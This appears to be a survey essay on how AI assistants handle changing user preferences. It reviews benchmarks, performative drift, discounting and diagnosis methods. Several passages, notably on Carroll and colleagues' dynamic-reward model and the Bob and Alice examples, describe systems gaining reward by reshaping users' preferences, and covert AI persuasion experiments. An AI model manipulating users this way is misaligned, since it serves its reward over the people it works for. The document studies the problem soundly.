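Many assistants search a user's history for relevant passages instead of reading all of it. Li and colleagues tested this by giving five models only ten turns from each history, chosen by keyword, by similarity of meaning or by date, and the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Search fails here because the crucial message doesn't resemble the question. For example, a remark about becoming a chief executive has little in common with a question about being respected or liked. Keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of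 the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

Notes didn't solve the problem either, although the models had instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for the change. If a model doesn't infer a new preference from a new job, its notes will probably still contain the old one.

### Interests that expire and preferences out of place

*PersonaMem-v3* tests whether assistants notice that a short-lived interest, such as planning a cruise, has ended. The assistant answers a question after the interest has ended, and a judge checks whether the answer still relies on it. Each of the 200 synthetic users is based on the pooled social-media activity of about ten real people with similar interests, to which GPT-5.5 added personal details and conversations.

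GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest 25.7% of the time when it worked from its own running notes about the user, and 51.4% of the time when it used Mem0, a memory system that stores short facts and retrieves those closest to the question. Agents that searched the raw history relied on it 37 to 40% of the time. A stored fact about a cruise may closely match a question about travel even when it is weeks out of date.

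Notes did best in *PersonaMem-v3* but worst in HorizonBench, possibly because the two benchmarks give different evidence that a user has changed. When a user in *PersonaMem-v3* finishes planning a cruise, their activity around it stops, and the notes include a section on what is currently active in the user's life. In HorizonBench, the only sign of a new preference is often a single mention of an event.

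Another task also covers needless change. The system has to use a short-lived interest to rank posts while it lasts, then stop using it. The eight systems in the study scored between 44.9 and 60.3 out of 100, but a single score doesn't show whether a system dropped interests too early or kept them too long.

In a third task, the user moves to another city without saying so and then asks for something local. Only their circumstances have changed, so the assistant should update the city and keep what it knows about their tastes. Scores ranged from 46.7% to 70.0%.

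*PersonaMem-v3* also tests whether assistants apply true information in the wrong context. An assistant recommending a hotel, for example, should not bring up the user's earlier interest in facial surgery. The systems scored between 75% and 87% on general questions that needed no personal details, and between 38% and 77% when the history contained a sensitive event such as a divorce or an illness. Across three tasks of this kind, replacing the full history with notes raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 57.0% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-5.5's from 75.4% to 71.0%, so a memory design that helps one model may harm another. These tasks mostly measure tact and privacy, and don't test whether an assistant would apply Mara's preference for long answers about contracts to questions about eggs.

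### Changes that a user considers and rejects

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, measured needless change directly. Their test, Intent-Eval, has 414 tasks in maths, programming, database queries and tool use. In one, a user wants the total cost of four bags and reveals the details over several messages. Partway through, she suggests buying two instead. The right answer is $150 if she goes ahead, but still $300 if she decides against it. In another version, she only asks clarifying questions about the number of bags.

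The table gives the average accuracy of eight models. For comparison, the researchers also put most versions into a single message.

| What the user does | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0% |
| Suggests a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Suggests a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

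Over several messages, accuracy fell by 5.6 points when the user revised the task and by 8.1 points when she considered a revision but kept the original. Clarifying questions alone lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so much of the drop had nothing to do with change. Accepted changes lowered it by 1.1 points more than clarifying questions did, and rejected changes by 3.6 points more.

The errors suggest that models treat whatever a user mentions as a current requirement. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved until the suggestion was added. When the user rejected the suggestion, 59.6% of the new errors contained it anyway, and when the user accepted it, 31.0% contained the old requirement. Repetition lowered accuracy further. In four models, four rejected suggestions lowered it by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of clarification. If Mara kept wondering aloud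 whether she would like longer answers and deciding that she wouldn't, a model with this weakness might start sending them.

The averages depend heavily on small models. Over all 414 tasks, Qwen3-8B fell from 49% to 30% after a rejected suggestion, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 61% to 58%. When the user accepted the change, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 62%, slightly above its baseline.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested whether models miss changes in longer dialogues, where users replace some requirements and withdraw others. Their test, IntentFlux, includes a withdrawn requirement only if still obeying it would change the grade. Eight models completely solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final requirements in one message. After the dialogues with the most changes, they completely solved between 18% and 26%.

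Conversation length alone can't explain this drop. In a control with the same number of turns but no changes, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message. With changes, it was 0.469. The control stated the whole task in its first message, which may be why extra turns lowered scores less than in Intent-Eval, where the details arrived gradually.

The researchers also gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, a perfectly accurate list of the requirements still in force, along with the dialogue. This raised its score from 0.367 to 0.549, still well short of 0.778. A list that a model compiled from the dialogue raised the score to 0.467, while two systems that summarised the conversation made little difference. As in HorizonBench, telling the model what the user now wants helped a great deal but was not enough.

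Both tests are about requests, and people can revise a request without changing their preferences. Someone who changes an order from four bags to two may have miscounted. Users also state their changes explicitly, so the tests show whether a model can follow a stated change, not whether it can detect one the user hasn't mentioned.

### Misstated requests and unannounced changes

An assistant may also have misunderstood the user in the first place. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, combined this problem with changing intent in Drift-Bench++, a test built from online shopping and customer-service tasks. Each simulated user begins with a request that misstates what they want. The test has 11 types of fault in four categories:

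- Faults of intention obscure the goal.
- Faults of premise rest on a false assumption.
- Faults of parameter leave out a necessary detail, as when a user asks for jeans that "fit my budget" without mentioning the limit of $20.
- Faults of expression make the wording ambiguous.

During the conversation, the user may add, drop or replace a requirement, or switch to another task, without announcing it. The agent's question can prompt such a change, since a user asked about colour may start to reconsider it. A typical user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 points and each rejected proposal 4, so 10 points are enough for five questions, or for two wrong proposals and one question.

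When Zhang and colleagues switched the changes off, agents succeeded more often on all three sets of tasks. Agents that were better at clarifying what the user wanted had a smaller drop in success when the changes were on. The changes are also hard to follow, as the table shows for two agents that run on DeepSeek V4 Pro with the changes on. One never asks the user anything, while the other asks questions, keeps a list of requirements and learns from earlier tasks.

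| Tasks | Agent | Success on all tasks | Success when the right answer changed | Failures after a change that fit the old intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Never asks | 53% | 46% | 10% |
| Shopping | Asks and learns | 58% | 53% | 8% |
| Retail service | Never asks | 50% | 33% | 66% |
| Retail service | Asks and learns | 71% | 61% | 74% |
| Airline service | Never asks | 47% | 29% | 35% |
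| Airline service | Asks and learns | 59% | 37% | 42% |

The last column measures missed change as the share of failures in which the agent's final answer would have been right for what the user wanted before the change. This was true of most failures in retail service but at most one in ten in shopping, perhaps because finding a product that meets every requirement is hard even when the requirements stay the same.

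Misunderstandings of this kind are also common with real users. The researchers examined 16,596 sessions with a commercial agent over ten weeks. Among sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% had a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. The sessions included every category of fault and every kind of change in the test. Sessions with a mismatch took more tool calls and received lower ratings.

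### What the tests leave out

None of these five tests scores whether the agent can tell a user who changed her mind from one it misunderstood from the start. Suppose the agent in Drift-Bench++ has been looking for black jeans, but the user wants grey ones. If it finds grey jeans, it succeeds whichever explanation it believes. The check for outdated answers comes closest, but it classifies the agent's failure afterward and doesn't show what the agent thought the cause was.

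Another benchmark, STALE by Li and colleagues, goes somewhat further. It tests whether a model recognises that a later remark has made an earlier fact or preference invalid, rejects the outdated assumption when a question contains it, and acts on the new information. It does not test whether the model can tell a change in the user from its own earlier mistake. Testing that would require pairs of users whose recent choices look the same, where one has changed and the other has always had a preference the assistant missed.

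The simulated users also change more neatly than real people do. In HorizonBench, every change has a date, a cause and one correct new preference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, the majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. The test therefore mostly rewards a model for guessing how people typically react to an event. But in the survey behind the test, most planned events were not followed by a marked shift in preferences. An assistant that inferred a new preference from every life event would often be wrong. HorizonBench wouldn't directly reveal this error, because its questions about unchanged preferences include no reply designed to catch it.

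Its users don't make slips either. The correct reply always fits their current preference, so the test can't show whether a model would mistake an odd choice for a change. *PersonaMem-v3* is more realistic in this respect because it includes posts that people skipped, and people can skip a post because they dislike it, are distracted or are in a hurry.

The newest models in these tests are GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which Li and colleagues ran only on parts of HorizonBench. On the same 200 questions with the full history, one scored 28.5% and the other 63.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 51.3% on the full set of questions about changed preferences, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. None of the five tests included the most recent models available in December 2026.

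## Changes the assistant causes, and which version of the person to serve

An assistant can cause the change it later detects. If a fault makes Mara's assistant send her long answers for a month, she may come to like them, and her choices will then look like those of someone whose taste changed for other reasons. By the strict definition, her preference has changed either way, but the cause matters because an assistant that changes what people want can make its own predictions come true.

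### How an assistant changes what people choose

The simplest way an assistant can change a person is by limiting what they see. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studied people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they could evaluate. Similarly, if Mara's assistant never shows her a table, she can't discover that she likes tables.

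An assistant's suggestions can influence even people who reject them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. Most people didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce the effect.

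Questions can also change people, as with the simulated shoppers who began to reconsider a colour after an agent asked about it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that asking about a preference helps to form it. They also cite evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A probe that makes Mara choose between two layouts could therefore give her a preference she didn't have before.

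### How a wrong model can come to look right

Once Mara has her new job, an assistant that always sends short answers misses 46% of the time. If she gives up on it for work questions and asks a colleague instead, its miss rate drops to 2%. Its model of her is as wrong as before, but it fits the questions she still asks it. Researchers call a model "performatively stable" when it appears optimal on the data that results from its use.

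The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a change endogenous if a deployed model causes it and exogenous if something else does. Endogenous change can be virtual drift, as when Mara stops asking about work, or real drift, as when months of short answers lead her to prefer brevity.

A wrong model can also look right because people defer to it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer on 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed, and on 0.3% where it agreed. If Mara deferred to her assistant's wrong guesses about what she wanted at the same 32.7% rate, an assistant that was right 60% of the time would appear right 73% of the time. People may defer less about their own wishes than about strangers' faces,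 but an assistant that shows its guess before asking would still tend to overestimate its accuracy.

Retraining doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) points out that each update to a model is likely to cause further drift. If Mara's assistant retrains on a record that now contains only household questions, it will become more confident in short answers, and she will have even less reason to ask it about work.

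### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a formal way to describe systems that can change the people they serve. Engineers usually model a system's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the system repeatedly acts and a fixed reward function evaluates each step. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five components:

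- a set of external states, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ, which include anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next s and θ from the current ones and the action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The system's actions can therefore change θ. The reward function for one cognitive state can also evaluate any step, including those that happen while the person is in another state. So a person can object now to something they would welcome after the system had changed them.

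In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Who evaluates the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | -100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | -100 | 100 |

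Suppose the system acts three times and adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step. Doing nothing totals 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracies every time totals -100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob has changed by the second step. The system does best by changing him, although in his natural state he would rate the whole sequence at -300.

A designer who assumes that Bob's preferences are fixed will treat all these rewards as coming from the same Bob, and so will miss that the system gained by changing him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this flaw. Each click reflects what the user likes at that moment, so the system gains if users turn into people who click more.

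How far ahead the system plans also matters. If it plans over only two steps, converting Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so it leaves him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a class of cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them, influence becomes optimal over a long enough period if the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it. But a system that plans over a short period will choose clickbait, because the clicks come at once and the loss of trust comes later.

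Simulations in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) show that a recommender's score can depend heavily on which version of the user's preferences is used to judge it. An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at each moment, which it had helped to shape, but -0.08 by the preferences they started with. A recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by the first measure and 6.21 by the second.

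### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluations a system should maximise.

| Notion | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person evaluates it at the time | Can reward changing the person |
| Final reward | Every step as the person evaluates it at the end | Ignores earlier objections to influence |
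| Initial reward | Every step as the person would have evaluated it at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Every step by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | Rules out improving on those preferences and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time reward, with no influence allowed | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
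| Myopic | Only the next step | Less capable, and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one cognitive state, judged to be the correct one | Someone has to decide which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Outcomes no worse than inaction for every cognitive state | Inaction may be the only option |

Every notion either permits undesirable influence in some case or is impractically cautious. Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD in particular because it would probably often recommend inaction. It does so for Bob, because in his natural state he prefers inaction to everything else. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

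The examples are simple and show only that each notion can fail, not how often. They also assume that the system knows all the reward functions, which a real assistant would have to estimate.

Another example suggests that no formula of this kind will always give the right answer. An AI fitness trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudge, but is glad of it once she is energised. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob.

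### Separating the assistant's effect from other causes

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's reward function evolves and how it would have evolved had the system done nothing. Nobody can observe how Mara's would have evolved, but a developer can estimate a suggestion's influence on a group of users by withholding it from some of them at random.

Suppose an assistant starts to offer "a fuller version" after each reply, and the developer withholds the offer from a randomly chosen group of users. The share who prefer long answers rises from 20% to 35% among users who see the offer, and from 20% to 30% among those who don't. The offer then accounts for about 5 of the 15 points, and something else, such as a change in what people use the assistant for, accounts for the other 10. This comparison doesn't show whether the offer changed Mara's preference.

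The developer could instead switch the offer on and off for the same user in randomly chosen weeks. That works for effects that fade quickly, but if the offer has given Mara a lasting taste for long answers, she will choose them in the weeks without it too, and the comparison will miss the effect.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a test for drift that a model's own predictions cause. It works in three stages:

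1. The test splits cases into groups by the value of some feature and gives each group a fixed prediction, whether or not it is right. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions.
2. For each period between swaps, it compares the first cases with the last ones to see whether cases with correct predictions became more or less common, and does the same for incorrect ones.
3. A statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ. If they do, the predictions are probably affecting which cases arrive.

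The swaps help separate the model's effect from outside change, since an outside trend is unlikely to reverse every time the predictions do. The researchers added self-caused drift to three real datasets. On two of them, the test detected all but the weakest drift almost every time. It failed on the third, in which one class made up only 0.172% of cases. The test also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without self-caused drift, which is high for a significance threshold of 1%.

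Ordinary drift detectors did worse at this task. One that looks for rising errors missed the drift caused by the model in every experiment, because the feedback lowered the error rate. ADWIN reliably detected this drift when it was strong enough, but could not distinguish it from drift with an outside cause.

The test also has to run before the model reaches a stable state, because after that there is no drift to detect. For Mara's assistant, that means before she stops asking about work. The test requires deliberately wrong predictions. The experiments used 100,000 cases each, so a developer would have to pool data from many users.

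### Experiments on preferences and opinions

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the type of topic, and asked people before and after whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
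|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The non-personal group makes it unlikely that the rise came from something outside the study, such as news about AI. The groups already differed considerably at the start, but the difference between them remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and excluding the rest may have made the groups less comparable.

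They also ran two laboratory experiments in which people were randomly assigned to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from the human conversations, because the share choosing AI rose only slightly in the first group, from about 68%, but fell substantially in the second, from about 62%.

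Even a real shift towards AI may not strictly be a change in preference. After talking to the AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. They may have always wanted this kind of listener and learned that an AI could be one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much smaller effect on political opinions. The experiment gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations relative to people with an unmodified chatbot. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

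The chatbot had few chances to use hidden persuasion, and 40% of the people assigned to that condition never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the persuasion affected only the other 60%, its average effect on them was still just 0.057. This is reassuring about politics, but less so about preferences like Mara's, because a chatbot could influence those through the length and tone of every reply, without waiting for a particular topic to come up.

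### Past, present and future selves

Knowing that an assistant caused a change in a person's preference does not settle whether the assistant should serve the new preference or the old one. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) notes that legitimate preference change is still hard to distinguish from undue influence in practice.

**The past self.** An assistant that serves the preferences a person had at the start has less to gain from changing them, but it may hold the person back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have come to question them. An assistant that serves the past self can also still influence the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet,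 even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then hates, and keep him there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that a system which learns only from historical preferences gives no weight to a person's future selves.

**The present self.** Serving what people want now respects their right to change their minds, and they are the ones who live with the result. The main objection is Bob's case, in which a system that serves whatever the person currently wants gains by making that person easier to please. People may also want things now that are bad for them later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers typically train models on preferences from single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing.

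**The future self.** People often understand their interests better in hindsight, and a student may later be grateful for work she resented. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should act in ways the person will still find acceptable when they look back. But Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back with approval, so Kanwal and Tran make later endorsement only one of several limits, alongside protection against manipulation. An assistant may also be unable to predict the future self, especially before a transformative experience such as having a child.

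The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests weighing the values of past, present and anticipated future selves together. The weights are hard to choose. Suppose the system acts three times and gives weight w to Bob's final evaluation and the rest to his initial one. Converting him is worth -300(1 - w) + 300w, and doing nothing is worth 30. The system should leave him alone if w is below 0.55 and convert him if it is above. Nothing in the example determines whether w should be above or below 0.55.

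The conflict is sharpest when someone has tried to restrict their own later choices. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard the instruction and order fast food. One view is that the assistant should refuse, because this is the situation she wanted help with. If she is only hungry, her preference hasn't changed in the strict sense, since hunger is part of the situation. But she may have recovered, or decided after careful thought that the rule was a mistake, and an assistant that refuses every such request leaves her no way to say so.

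The opposite view is that the assistant should always follow Alice's latest request. This respects her autonomy now but prevents her from binding herself. As a compromise, she could say in advance how she can cancel the rule, for example by asking twice, a day apart and after a meal. That would let her change her mind while protecting her from a passing appetite, but it would not protect her from the assistant. In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly, after which she could calmly ask twice to cancel the rule.

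## What the assistant should do under each diagnosis

An assistant that has decided to serve Mara's current preferences must still decide what to do about its record of her old choices and the actions it took because of them. Both decisions depend on why its predictions failed.

### Giving old evidence less weight

If Mara's preference has changed and the assistant knows when, it can fit its model to the choices she has made since. Usually it doesn't know the date, or the change was gradual. In those cases, it can use all her choices but give older ones less weight.

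Non-stationary direct preference optimisation, which dates from 2024, applies this idea to language models. The ordinary method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of responses and makes it more likely to produce the ones people preferred. It treats a comparison from two years ago like one from yesterday, so if tastes have changed, the old comparisons act like labelling mistakes. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply each comparison's influence on the training by

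weight = γ^age

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 10 steps old counts for 60% of a new one, and a comparison that is 50 steps old counts for about 8%.

In the earlier record of a hundred choices, ninety were short. If the ten long ones are spread evenly and each choice is one step, a tally with γ = 0.95 switches to "long" after 12 long requests in a row, instead of more than eighty. The disadvantage is that the assistant can never become very sure of her taste, because however long the record, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 39 equally weighted choices. At three choices a week, that is three months of evidence, even if her taste has been the same for five years.

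Son and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, with one program labeling the older comparisons and another labeling the newer ones. When a late switch left few examples of the new preferences to learn from and most labels had changed, discounting improved accuracy on the new preferences by up to 20 percentage points. When the two programs disagreed about 70% of the comparisons or fewer, or when nothing had changed, discounting did about as well as the ordinary method. In a test of gradual change, survey answers drifted from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting scored above 60%, while ordinary training scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, made no meaningful difference.

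The right value of γ depends on how much people change, which an assistant rarely knows. The theoretical analysis assumes a known limit on the total change, and in one set of experiments Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch. The exact value may not matter much, since in a simpler simulation the final accuracy was about the same for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9. But all the changes were simulated, and the data represented a group's opinions, so these results don't show how well discounting works for one person with a short record.

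Giving Mara's old choices a low weight is also safer than deleting them. She may go back to short answers when a project ends, and her old choices may later be the only evidence of whether she changed at all.

### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Discounting by age weakens everything the assistant knows about Mara, including preferences that haven't changed. PEARL, the selective method that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy published in November 2026, is meant to avoid this. It chooses which of several responses to show a user, who rates that response from 0 to 1.

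1. For each user, PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors, ε, which starts at 0.5. After each rating, the new average is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.
2. It adds a bonus of 4 × ε × σ to the predicted rating of each response and shows the one with the highest total. Here σ is the model's uncertainty about responses with those features, which is high when it has seen few of them. If recent predictions were good, the bonus is small and PEARL shows the response it expects the user to like best. If they were bad, it tries responses it knows less about.
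3. Each new rating lowers the uncertainty about responses with similar features.
4. If the error was larger than ε, PEARL raises that uncertainty again, by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The uncertainty can never exceed its level before the model had any data.
5. From time to time, PEARL retrains its model on recent ratings.

Suppose ε is 0.1 for Mara, and PEARL predicts a rating of 0.8 for a short answer that she then rates 0.3. The error is 0.5, so step 4 applies, and ε rises to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38, which nearly quadruples the bonus for uncertain responses. If the next two errors are 0.1 each, ε falls to about 0.18 and then 0.13. A single odd rating therefore raises the bonus just as the first sign of a lasting change would, but the bonus falls quickly if later errors are small.

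In the main experiments, the researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that their best response became their worst. The table gives the average rating of the responses each method chose. A method that always knew the best response would have scored 0.875.

| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | PEARL without step 4 | No bonus for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 |
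| Half | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| Three quarters | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

These gains came after ten passes through the same data, which averaged only about 3.3 interactions per user. After the first pass, with half the users reversed, PEARL led the method without a bonus by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. With a quarter reversed, it trailed by 1.3 points. A real assistant sees each of Mara's choices once, so the first pass may be a better guide to how it would perform.

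The experiments also don't include the case that selective forgetting is meant for, which is a partial change. They reverse all of a user's ratings, whereas Mara might change her mind about length and still care about accuracy. When the reversal was gradual, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of the method without a bonus, but only 0.2 points ahead of the version without step 4. Restoring uncertainty after every rating, instead of only after surprising ones, lowered PEARL's score from 0.641 to 0.637, so waiting for a surprise added little.

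PEARL reacts to every surprise in the same way, which limits what it can do about a mistaken model. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy divided users into three groups by how well the model predicted them when nothing changed. With half the users reversed, PEARL's advantage was 3.9 points for the best-predicted group, 1.9 for the middle group and negligible for the worst-predicted. If a model has always lacked something important about a person, its errors are large from the start, so ε stays high and a new error seldom counts as surprising. The researchers suggest adding a test that would identify drift before errors build up. PEARL would then respond sooner, but the test, like other drift alarms, wouldn't show whether the person had changed or the model had been mistaken.

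### Keeping the evidence and adding a feature

If the model lacked topic as an input, the assistant should add it and refit the model to Mara's whole record. In the earlier example with 30 choices, she picked the short answer for 19 of 20 household questions and 1 of 10 work questions. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the refitted model gives a probability of 0.91 that she wants a short answer to a household question. If the assistant had discarded the 20 choices from before the failures, it would have only two household choices left, and its estimate would be 0.75.

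Before adding a new input, the assistant should check whether it already has the right one but has failed to recognise a new case of it. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that learned to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop while the laptop stood in one place. Someone then moves the laptop. When the arm passes over it, the person pushes the arm away, and the robot can't explain the push from what it has learned about that part of the table.

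The robot calculates what effect the same push would have had with the laptop at its old position. In one simulation, the push would have lowered the total penalty for being near the laptop from 20.13 to 18.6 without affecting the other feature, distance from a vase. So the laptop feature explains the push, and the robot moves that feature to the new position. If no feature had explained the push even after this shift, the robot would have concluded that one was missing and asked the person to teach it.

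Mara's assistant might similarly have learned to recognise work questions by her employer's name. If she then changed jobs, it would treat her new work questions as household ones. It should respond by broadening its idea of work to include the new job. If it added a separate feature for each employer, it would have to relearn her preferences each time she changed jobs.

Lourenço and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, with two objects and two features. The method assumes that a person corrects one thing at a time, and someone has to decide how close a fit must be. It also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people express their preferences, a problem the researchers leave to future work.

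Another way to find the right feature is to ask. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when the mug is glass. Their method has four stages:

1. The user sees the failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. The program looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot do what the user did. Here, it finds that the robot would have succeeded if the mug had been ceramic.
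3. It shows the user this imagined success beside the real failure, and asks whether the material should matter.
4. If the user says no, the program makes copies of the demonstration with mugs of every other material, and trains the robot on all of them.

People need this help. In a pilot study, five participants tried to pick out the relevant features without seeing an imagined success, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people each judged 12 failures in simulated tasks. They were significantly better at identifying the cause after seeing the comparison. When the proposed feature mattered for the task, they said so 79% of the time.

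However, Peng and colleagues told participants what the robot was supposed to do, such as go to the blue object. The 79% therefore measures how well people apply a goal someone has given them. People may know less about what drives their own preferences, as the study of AI help with emails suggested. The method also needs a list of possible features in advance.

Mara's assistant could show her two three-line answers, one about soup that she accepted and one about a contract that she sent back, and ask whether the topic should make a difference. If she says yes, the assistant should check her answer against the record by testing whether a model that includes topic predicts her old work choices better than a model without it. If it doesn't, she may be describing how she feels now, or something other than topic may explain her choices.

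The assistant can also combine the two remedies. If the model left out topic and Mara's household preference has also changed, the assistant should add topic, keep her old work choices at full weight, and discount only her old household choices.

### Past decisions and standing permissions

A mistaken model was already wrong when the assistant acted on it. Suppose that last autumn the assistant summarised a supplier's contract for Mara in three lines and left out the renewal clause. If she has always wanted full answers about work, that summary was too short even then, and she may still not know about the clause. The assistant should look for past decisions that relied on the same error and tell her about the ones that still have consequences. It doesn't need to mention a restaurant it chose badly in March. To find these decisions, it needs a log of which note or prediction each action was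 based on.

If her preference has changed instead, the three-line summary was what she wanted when she got it, so there is no error to repair. The assistant should check what it is still doing because of the old preference. The assistant may be sending her a weekly digest cut to three lines, hiding long newsletters, or replying to routine messages in her name with a single sentence. She may have approved each of these when she liked brevity.

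Permissions need more care than settings, because the assistant's inference may be wrong. If the assistant suspects that Mara has changed, it can pause a permission, since she then only has to answer one question. But it should get her agreement before widening a permission, for example before sending more to clients because she seems to have become more relaxed about what it sends.

A change in someone's circumstances can make a permission out of date even when the preference model is still accurate. If Mara starts a new job, she may still like the same kinds of answers, but the assistant probably should no longer read her old employer's calendar. If the assistant instead misheard her, it should remove the false entry and undo any changes based on it, such as turning on longer replies after her remark about a report.

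If the failures are noise, the assistant should leave its model of the person unchanged. Suppose Mara wants a short answer nine times in ten, at random. An assistant that always sends short answers is wrong 10% of the time. One that updates to match her latest choice is wrong whenever two choices in a row differ, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

### When a question is worth the interruption

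The assistant often has to act before it knows the diagnosis. Suppose it must decide whether to keep using Mara's old choices. If it discards them and her preference hasn't changed, it has to relearn her tastes, a loss of 4. If it keeps them and her preference has changed, it continues to serve her badly, a loss of 10. Asking her carries a loss of 1, and we assume for now that her answer settles the matter. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

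If p is the probability that she has changed, the expected loss is 10p for keeping the record, 4(1 - p) for discarding it, and 1 for asking, whatever p is.

| Probability of a change | Keep | Discard | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Keep |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Discard |

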